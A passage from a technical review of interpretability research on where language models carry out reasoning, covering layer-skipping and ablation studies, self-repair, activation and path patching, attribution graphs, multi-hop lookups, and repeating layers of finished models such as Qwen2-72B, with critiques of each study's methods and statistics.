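where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers at later positions. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the order of the effects is reversed, it is 3. The score didn't rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of hops on MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. Each level had 20 examples.

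In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the state of one token at one layer with an average state. In an arithmetic example, all the numbers stayed important until about the middle of the stack, including those that only a later step should need. The researchers take these results as evidence that the models don't solve problems by breaking them into parts and combining the answers.

The depth score alone doesn't fully support that conclusion. The score is an average, so it would stay the same if an extra hop made fuller use of layers that were already active. It also counts only effects on later positions, so it misses any chain of steps that starts and finishes at a single position. The erasure test doesn't have the second problem, but it covers only a few individual prompts.

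Hu and colleagues found similar underuse of depth in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions or to imitate a reasoning model. This underuse may not be inevitable, because when Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation used higher layers. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, which shares weights across layers, but this comparison used only four examples.

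### Single layers that mathematics depends on

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) skipped one layer at a time and measured accuracy on whole problems. They used Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers). For each, they tested the base model and three versions trained further: one to follow instructions, one on a stronger model's solutions, and one by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

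In both families, a few layers stood out. Removing the most critical ones, layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, cut accuracy by 60 to 80% on GSM8K and MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts, the largest falls were only 10 to 30%, and no layer stood out as clearly. The critical layers were the same in all four versions of each model and at every level of difficulty, so further training seems to have improved the models without changing which layers were critical.

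The researchers also tried removing only part of a layer. Both the attention step and the MLP mattered at Qwen's layer 23, but removing the MLP did nearly all the damage at Llama's layer 18. In a separate analysis, they clustered token states from one long prompt per task and found that the clusters changed most around the critical layers. They call this analysis exploratory.

The altered models' answers give a better idea of what went wrong. One problem says that Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and asks how long 120 pages will take. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out 0.4 pages per minute and decided to divide 120 by 0.4, but it wrote 2400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama set up the right division, 20 by 8, but got 4 instead of 2.5. These are single examples, but they suggest that the critical layers may help with calculation more than with deciding what to calculate, both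 of which count as "mathematical reasoning".

### Middle layers or late layers

Newer studies disagree about which layers reasoning needs. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue for the middle layers. They repeated the skipping and subtraction tests, mainly on Qwen3-8B, and found that interfering with middle layers caused the largest changes in what later layers added. They also trained probes to recognise patterns such as ABBA in one set of words ("cat dog dog cat") and tested them on another ("oil pig pig oil"). Probes that used the contributions of middle layers transferred best.

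Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, which those layer-level tests don't. They ranked the attention heads of Gemma3-12B by whether they seemed to combine information or merely preserve it, then removed them in order. Removing the combining heads first hurt accuracy most, removing random heads hurt less, and removing the preserving heads hurt least. The comparison with random heads makes this stronger evidence than a simple ablation. But the combining heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so the result could reflect either their supposed role or their depth. A better comparison would use random heads from the same layers.

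Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, place reasoning in the late layers. They skipped each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, in turn. Errors on GSM8K and MATH500 rose most when the skipped layer was in the last third, layers 19 to 27. But they limited answers to 128 tokens, which is too short for many worked solutions, so a layer could look critical to reasoning just because skipping it makes the model's answers too long to finish.

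They also report that reinforcement learning has to change the late layers for reasoning to improve, but their figures don't support this for text problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score on those problems from 26 to 34. The score also reached 34 when they kept the late layers fixed during training, and 38 when they kept the middle layers fixed.

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) locate recall in earlier layers and reasoning in deeper ones. They selected layers, heads and neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were more active on one kind of task than the other, then disabled them. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling the same number of random components lowered both by 2%.

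This is a good design because general damage can't easily explain two opposite patterns. But there were only 30 prompts of each kind, so 14% is about four answers. Some of the reasoning prompts were very easy. In one, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in, so it could just copy "Europe". And the layers that were consistently more strongly linked to reasoning across repeated splits of the data were 1, 2 and 18, which doesn't fit the description "deeper layers".

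Sahoo and colleagues added noise to layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the model was most sensitive at layers 6 to 9 and 13, with the highest score, 0.34, at layer 6. The test used 50 GSM8K problems. If the model's normal accuracy on them was close to the 61% it scored on a larger set, a score of 0.34 means about ten lost answers. Noise at four other layers improved accuracy, with scores as low as about −0.25, or about seven extra correct answers. Noise is unlikely to help that much, so chance probably accounts for a good part of the differences between layers. The same study found the largest hidden states in layers 20 to 28, so ranking layers by hidden-state size would have picked out different layers.

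| Study | Model | Task | Intervention | Effect | Layers singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia | General text | Delete, swap | 72–95% of top predictions kept | First and last are most sensitive |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 10 GSM8K problems | Skip, subtract | Upper half barely affects later tokens | First half supports later computation |
| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH500 | Skip | Accuracy falls by 60–80% | 23 of 28; 15 and 18 of 32 |
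| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and others | GSM8K | Skip, subtract, remove heads | Largest changes in later layers' contributions | Middle |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GSM8K, MATH500 | Skip | Largest rise in errors | 19–27 of 28 |
| Fartale and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60 recall and reasoning prompts | Disable selected components | Reasoning falls by 14%, random control by 2% | Deeper for reasoning, earlier for recall |
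| Sahoo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50 GSM8K problems | Noise | Up to 34% of accuracy lost | 6–9 and 13 of 28 |

Part of the disagreement is about labels. Nepal et al. and Li et al. used the same intervention on related 28-layer models, and their results agree, because Qwen's layer 23 falls within the late third. Llama's critical layers, 15 and 18 of 32, fall in the middle third, so the critical layers may be in the middle in some model families and late in others.

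The choice of measure also matters. In a single model, Csordás and colleagues found middle layers that had a large effect on the layers above them, and late layers that had little effect on other layers but were still needed to predict the right token. The results of Zhang and colleagues, who measured changes in later layers, are therefore compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who measured errors. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports the effects of removing layers across several tasks and models. Early layers mattered most for retrieval and middle-to-deep layers for reasoning, but here too the pattern depended strongly on the measure, as well as on the model.

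The noise result is harder to reconcile because Qwen2.5-Math-7B was most sensitive to noise more than ten layers below layer 23, which was critical in a closely related Qwen model. The simpler explanation is that later layers can amplify noise, and noise added at layer 6 passes through more than 20 of them, while noise added near the top passes through only a few. The model's additional training in mathematics could also have shifted the important layers.

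### From lost accuracy to the location of reasoning

A layer may do no reasoning even if skipping it reliably lowers accuracy on reasoning problems, because accuracy also depends on recall, calculation and formatting. The usual control is a second task that also requires these skills but needs no reasoning. In Nepal and colleagues' study, TriviaQA partly serves this purpose, but it involves no arithmetic and its answers are short.

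Answer length alone could produce much of the contrast between mathematics and trivia. Suppose skipping a layer causes a wrong token at 1% of positions on every task, and any wrong token spoils the answer. A five-token answer would be correct 95% of the time, since $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$, but a 100-token solution only 37% of the time. If the error rate were 0.1%, the 100-token solution would be correct 90% of the time. A small difference between two layers could therefore make one look critical to mathematics and the other almost irrelevant, while both looked harmless on trivia. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real models sometimes correct their mistakes. A fairer test would give the model a correct partial solution and score only the next number, or use problems with one-token answers and no written working.

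Removal also creates hidden states that didn't occur in training, so later layers may fail even if the missing information didn't matter. Lad and colleagues think this contributes to the collapse when they remove the first layer. Mean ablation and resample ablation reduce this problem. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs, which keeps what is typical and removes what is specific to the current problem. Resample ablation uses the output from a different prompt, a form of activation patching (copying an internal state from one run into another). If skipping a layer ruins accuracy but mean ablation doesn't, the later layers needed the constant part of its output, not the part specific to the problem. For noise, the matching control is a disturbance of the same size elsewhere in the model.

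Removing a layer can also do little harm even when the layer matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its output alone adds to the answer's score, with the total change in the score when they removed the layer. For most layers and prompts, the total change was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be larger because removal also deprives later layers of information. In one example, when they disabled attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, and some MLP steps that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. This happened even though the model had trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have taught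 it to cope with missing ones.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads on ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Self-repair is $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$, where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score, and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, mostly in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

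Some of it, possibly 30%, requires no response from later heads or MLPs. Disabling a head usually makes the final hidden state shorter. The final Norm then divides by a smaller number, which increases everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after, and nothing else changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

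If the score is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is only 1.02, the change is $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$. Rescaling alone makes up for 0.19 of the 0.5 that would otherwise be lost. Zero ablation is especially prone to this. In a small Pythia model, zero-ablating one head sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping.

A small fall in accuracy is weak evidence that a layer isn't involved, because later layers can compensate for its removal. Researchers can check for this by recording what every later layer contributes before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did. They can also hold later components at their original outputs so that they can't respond, as Rushing and Nanda did to isolate the effect of rescaling, or remove the suspected backup along with the original layer.

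Removing several layers at once can reveal dependence that single removals miss, but the results are harder to interpret. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) removed eight layers from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which fills in masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The model kept 94% of its original GSM8K accuracy when the selection method avoided removing neighbouring layers together, but only 40% when the method could choose consecutive layers. Neighbouring layers may compensate for each other's removal, which they can't do when they are removed together. But a gap of eight layers also gives the next layer a far less familiar input than several short gaps do, which could explain the drop too.

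## Tracing the heads and paths behind a reasoning step

Skipping a layer disables all of its heads and its MLP at once, so it can't show which of them carried out a particular step. Researchers instead copy an internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another and check whether the second run's answer changes to match the first's. Repeating this for many components, and for the connections between them, can reveal a circuit.

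### Activation patching

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. In this pair, only the city changes:

- Clean prompt: "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" (Austin)
- Corrupted prompt: "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" (Sacramento)

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure with three runs. The first runs the clean prompt and saves what each component adds to the residual stream. The second runs the corrupted prompt and records only the final scores. The third runs the corrupted prompt again but replaces one component's output, such as a single head's, with the saved clean version. The layers above then compute from the altered state. If the answer moves towards Austin, that component carries information about what differs between the prompts.

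Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the effect with the logit difference, here the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento". The recovered share is

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With made-up scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Run | Austin | Sacramento | Logit difference |
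|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Patched | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The patch recovers $(2+5)/(5+5) = 0.7$ of the difference. A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A negative share means the component works against the right answer. Such components can be hard to detect when the effect is measured in probabilities, because a probability already close to zero can't fall much further.

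Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the prompts. The Dallas–Oakland pair can show where the model represents the city or the state, but not where it represents the request for a capital, because both prompts ask for one.

How the prompt is corrupted also affects the results. Some studies add random noise to the key words instead of replacing them. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time. With noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16, but the peak nearly disappeared when they replaced the words. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms by producing states unlike those it usually processes. A sharp peak is therefore not enough to show that a certain layer stores a fact or carries out a reasoning step.

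Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying corrupted states into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two directions can give different results. Copying clean states into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary.

Suppose the corrupted prompt asks for the largest city of the state containing Oakland, so that both the state and the question differ. Restoring only the component that represents Texas, or only the one that represents "capital", doesn't produce "Austin". Corrupting either one in the clean run removes the answer, so corruption finds both. If two heads can each do the same job, restoring either is enough, but corrupting only one changes little because the other still works. Self-repair creates this redundancy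 in real models.

### Path patching and gradient estimates

Patching a component can change everything computed after it, so the result doesn't show which later component used the information. Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from another. For example, a head that represents "Dallas" might affect the answer only through a later head that represents "Texas", or it might also raise the score of "Austin" directly. Ordinary patching could give the same result in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them by changing what the first head sends to the output while the second head still receives the original signal.

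Testing every path is expensive. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 500,000 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair needs its own run. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients. For a connection from component $i$ to component $j$, the basic estimate is

$$s_{i \to j} = \left(a_i^{\text{clean}} - a_i^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \nabla_j m$$

where $a_i$ is the output of component $i$, $m$ is a measure such as the logit difference, and $\nabla_j m$ is the rate at which $m$ changes as the input to component $j$ changes. A few runs are enough to score all the connections.

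The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant between the two prompts, which is often wrong. Suppose $m = x^2$, and $x$ is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean one. The true change in $m$ is 4, but the slope at $x = 0$ is 0, so the estimate is 0. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slopes at several points between the two runs. With five evenly spaced points from 0 to 1.6, the average slope is 1.6 and the estimate becomes $1.6 \times 2 = 3.2$. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) uses this method with five steps between the corrupted and clean input embeddings. It then takes the highest-scoring connections, for example the top 2.5%, as the proposed circuit.

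### Testing a proposed circuit

A list of high-scoring connections may still be unable to produce the answer. To test this, the researcher runs the clean prompt but gives every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the original difference that remains:

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

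This is the same calculation as the recovered share, applied to a whole circuit. A score near 1 means that the circuit is sufficient for these prompts, but not that it is the smallest or only circuit that works. If the model has two interchangeable routes to the answer, a circuit that contains only one can get a perfect score.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Heads and MLPs are often too coarse to be the units of a circuit, since one MLP contributes to many unrelated computations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of features. These are units that are mostly inactive and often respond to a recognisable concept. They labelled each feature by looking at texts that activate it. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For Anthropic's Claude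 3.5 Haiku (released October 2024), the largest substitute had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. It reconstructed the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 22%.

To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing error back in, and they fix the attention patterns and the Norm divisors at the values from the original run. The substitute then produces exactly the original output. It also becomes linear enough that the effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is a simple product,

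$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows that run from the input tokens through the features to the output. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove features with little influence on the output and group similar ones by hand.

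In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-name features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so a remembered association between the two cities contributes alongside the two-step route.

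The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested its main findings on Haiku itself. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that promote capitals, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

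They then changed the middle step from Texas to California. To identify the California features, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, so the later layers must have used the represented state to find its capital. The researchers also activated features for places that aren't US states, and some of these needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

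The swap shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but not how much that route normally contributes compared with the shortcut. The swap was also a stronger intervention than just removing Texas. The example is also one of the method's successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The graphs are computed with attention patterns held fixed, so they also don't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an induction head that completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not that the head found it by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph didn't show how the model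 recognised 1945 as correct.

The graphs are also better evidence for the order of steps than for their depth. A single feature can write to many layers, so it can stand in for a long chain of similar operations. On one prompt about Copenhagen, a substitute model whose features each wrote to only one layer had a path of seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced that path to features in layer 1. If the original model reinforces the concept gradually over many layers, the shorter path does not show this.

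### Where each hop appears

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where six Llama and Pythia models carry out each step of a two-step question. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model could still answer with either the song or the word "performer" removed.

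They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into another prompt and uses the model to generate a description of it. The new prompt lists examples such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation" and ends with a placeholder. The researchers replace the placeholder's state with the copied one and check whether the generated text names the entity they are looking for.

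For questions that the models answered correctly, John Lennon or the equivalent first became readable at the last token of "Imagine", on average 14 to 34% of the way up the stack, depending on the model. The final answer first became readable at the last token of the question, 38 to 51% of the way up. The MLP steps that made the right word the top prediction came later. By these averages, the result of the second hop is usually present by about the middle of the stack, although Biran and colleagues describe the hop as happening in the later layers.

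They also tested whether information moves between the two positions, partly by blocking the last token's attention, across seven layers, to the end of the first hop. They detected a transfer in 78 to 97% of the correctly answered questions by combining this test with two ways of reading the last token's state.

The evidence for the order of the steps is good, but the exact layers are uncertain. Patchscopes runs the copied state through more layers of the model, which may finish the lookup themselves, so a hop can seem to happen earlier than it does. The method also failed to find the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 25 to 54% of correctly answered questions. In three of the six models, the bridge entity first appeared at the last token slightly later on average than the final answer did. The two averages cover different sets of questions, so this doesn't disprove the proposed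 sequence, but it suggests that the last token doesn't always receive an explicit "John Lennon" before it produces "Yoko Ono".

If the second hop happens at the last token of the question, the depth score that Csordás and colleagues used would largely miss it, which may be why the score didn't rise with the number of hops.

### Copying a late state into an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues collected two-hop questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own. They suspected that the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop, sometimes became available only after the layers that could look up the second fact.

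To test this, they used a method they call back-patching: they recorded a token's state at one layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. For example, a state moved from layer 20 to layer 8 goes through the layers in between a second time. The table shows the average layer at which each hop's result first became readable for correctly answered questions, and the share of incorrectly answered questions that back-patching could correct at either position.

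| Model | Layers | First hop | Second hop | Repaired at end of first hop | Repaired at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

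This suggests why a second pass through the same layers might help. Suppose only layers 10 to 18 can look up the capital of a state, but "Texas" doesn't reach the last token until layer 20. In an ordinary run, that is too late for those layers to use it. If the hidden state then goes back through the model from layer 8, layers 10 to 18 receive "Texas" and can supply "Austin".

The repair rates are generous estimates, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and some may succeed by luck, especially if there are few plausible answers. A useful control would be to make the same number of attempts with a different disturbance, such as random noise. Back-patching also preserved 100% of the originally correct answers, but under the same rule this only means that, for each question, at least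 one pair kept the answer correct.

The pattern of successes makes it less likely that all of the repairs were luck. At the last token in Llama 2 13B, copying worked best from upper layers to lower ones, as the researchers' account predicts. The timing evidence is weaker because the bridge entity appeared later in failed questions than in correct ones in only four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two.

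Even if most of the repairs are genuine, two explanations remain possible. The later layers may lack the facts needed for the second hop, or the model may run out of layers. Back-patching provides both access to earlier layers' weights and more computation, so its success doesn't show which explanation is correct. The repair rates also don't predict how well layer repetition will work, because back-patching changes one position and uses the best pair of layers for each question, while layer repetition usually reruns every position through the same block for all questions.

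A small transformer shows more clearly how depth can limit the number of steps. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann and colleagues studied a model trained to find paths through trees. The model started at the goal and worked back towards the root, moving up about one level per layer. The number of layers therefore limits how far this search can go, unless the model has another way to cover the remaining distance. But the model learned only this task, and a language model trained on varied text may have no comparable circuit.

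### Heads for deduction

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, traced longer chains of deduction in four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The problems consist of facts such as "K is true" and rules such as "If K then U". The models write out each deduction in a fixed symbolic format, so their reasoning isn't purely latent. The researchers examined each model's internal activity just before it writes a decisive token, such as one that selects a fact or a rule.

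They scored each attention head by activation patching. For every kind of decision, they changed the relevant facts or rules in the prompt, restored one head's output from the original prompt, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. Heads that read facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers than heads that made the decisions. In the same model, heads in layers 17 to 19 and in layers 28 and 30 combined the information for different decisions.

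To connect the heads, the researchers used a form of path patching. For an earlier head $e$ and a later head $r$, they measured

$$S_{e \to r} = P(\text{token} \mid a_r = \tilde{a}_r) - P(\text{token}),$$

where $\tilde{a}_r$ is the later head's output on the clean prompt when only the earlier head is corrupted. If the score is strongly negative, the right token depends on information that passes from $e$ to $r$. Heads in between can respond to the corruption too, so a connection found this way may be indirect.

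The researchers then disabled the top five heads for each of six roles (eight in the largest model), or about 3% of all heads. The share of correct deduction steps fell to nearly zero in all four models. Disabling a random 3% of heads did much less damage. The models still wrote in the required format, so formatting failures don't explain the drop. The researchers had identified the heads using artificial problems, but disabling them also reduced performance on two established logic benchmarks to roughly chance.

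These heads are necessary for the task, but they may not be specific to it. Nguyen and colleagues found that disabling all the selected heads lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, substantially more than disabling the same number at random, although their introduction describes the effect on MMLU as slight. The heads may perform general operations, such as finding a matching item earlier in the text, that deduction uses heavily.

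The study also left out the MLPs. Some of the heads it found are close to layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Nepal and colleagues found that layer critical to mathematics, mainly because of its MLP, so the two studies may have found different mechanisms at similar depths.

### Arithmetic and language circuits

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the attribution graph has parallel paths rather than a single chain of hops. One path estimates the size of the sum, and another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The results combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which is still about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit the same pattern, since 6 + 6 would end in 2.

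Kisako and colleagues asked whether calculation and language use separate circuits. They compared ten tasks in five models, with 500 pairs of prompts per task. The tasks included three-term sums written in digits, the same sums in words, subject–verb agreement, and naming the category of a word such as "rose". One measure of similarity was the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either:

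$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the two sets of connections. The other was cross-task faithfulness, which measures how much of one task's original result survives when only another task's circuit carries clean information.

The table gives some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B, with each circuit limited to 2.5% of the model's connections.

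| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Subject–verb agreement | Word categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Word categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The two arithmetic circuits, one for digits and one for number words, are nearly interchangeable, but they are almost useless for the language tasks. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language circuits are largely separate.

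The scores in the other direction are harder to interpret. The subject–verb circuit recovers 0.24 of the result on sums in digits, compared with 0.60 for the arithmetic circuit itself. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding scores are 0.02 and 0.41, so the transfer varies greatly between models. The study reports no scores for random sets of connections, which would show whether the 0.24 reflects shared mechanisms or is what any circuit of that size might recover. Even the arithmetic circuit recovers only 0.60 of the result, so much of the calculation depends on connections outside it.

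The circuit for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words, which requires no calculation, scores 0.48 on sums, possibly because the two tasks share steps such as reading the numbers. The transfer weakened when the researchers used the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 faithfulness on its own task, so some of the extra connections in the fixed-size circuit may have contributed to the transfer.

Low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits are independent. Two random sets that each contain 2.5% of a model's connections would have an expected IoU of only about 0.013, so even a low value can be well above chance. A few shared connections can also carry most of the information, but IoU weights all connections equally. The method may also pick different but interchangeable routes for two tasks.

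High overlap is also ambiguous. Two tasks may share connections because they require the same reasoning, or only because both involve reading numbers and producing a one-word answer. A shared connection may also carry different information in each task. The most convincing evidence would be changing a shared component and seeing the predicted errors in both tasks. Lindsey and colleagues did something like this with the features that combine a final 6 with a final 9. These features were active in ordinary sums and when Haiku predicted the year in a journal citation. Replacing them with features for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

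The circuits for arithmetic and grammar could occupy the same layers even if they shared no connections, so repeating a block of layers could rerun parts of both.

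## Running layers of a finished model twice

Repeating a block reruns all the circuits inside it, so researchers can try it without first tracing those circuits. Ng tried repeating every possible block in a model and kept those that raised its scores. Others have since copied the method or looked for methods that need less computation. Their results conflict on which layers to repeat and which models benefit.

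### Scanning every block

Ng names a block by a pair of numbers $(i, j)$, counting layers from 0. The model runs layers 0 to $j-1$, returns to layer $i$, and continues from there to the end. In a 9-layer model, the pair (2, 7) gives this path:

$$0 \to 1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 5 \to 6 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 5 \to 6 \to 7 \to 8$$

Layers 2 to 6 run twice, which makes 14 layer applications instead of 9. The only new connection is from layer 6 back to layer 2, which normally receives layer 1's output.

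For a given $j$, the block can start at any of the $j$ layers from 0 to $j-1$. A model with $L$ layers therefore has

$$1 + 2 + \dots + L = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

possible blocks. For 80 layers that is 3,240, and the unmodified model brings the number of variants to 3,241. The count includes single layers and the whole stack, but not blocks that run three times or combinations of separate blocks.

With this many variants, each test has to be short. One of Ng's tests was 16 arithmetic questions, many of them cube roots, which the model had to answer without written working. The scoring must include partial credit, because the baseline for Qwen3.5-27B was 0.8763, which isn't a multiple of 1/16. The other test was 16 scenarios from EQ-Bench, in which the model rates how strongly a character feels various emotions.

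The two tests have little in common, so if repeating a block raises both scores, it probably improves more than one narrow skill. But a single item can move a score by up to 0.06, and with thousands of variants, some blocks will look good by luck.

### Seven layers of Qwen2-72B

In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, the first post in the series, Ng (2026) described repeating layers in the 80-layer model Qwen2-72B. Ng chose the block (45, 52), so layers 45 to 51 ran twice, adding about 9% to the computation. In mid-2024 this version took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of downloadable models.

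Ng gave the changes on the leaderboard's six benchmarks as percentages of the original scores. Dividing each new score by one plus its relative change gives the original score. For MuSR, the original score is $23.72 / 1.1772 = 20.15$.

| Benchmark | Tests | Before | After | Points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.05% |
| BBH | Varied hard tasks | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.51% |
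| MATH, level 5 | Competition problems | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.16% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.58% |
| MuSR | Multi-step puzzles in stories | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.72% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.31% |

The average rose by 1.15 points. MuSR rose by 3.57 points, which is a 17.7% increase only because the original score was low. Ng announced the result in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, under the username dnhkng. The IFEval score fell, although Ng wrote that performance had improved on all the benchmarks.

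The result is still better evidence than a high score on the scan, because Ng hadn't used any of the six benchmarks to choose the block. The two largest gains were on tests that rely heavily on multi-step reasoning. The leaderboard scored MuSR by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, so that gain can't have come from a longer chain of thought.
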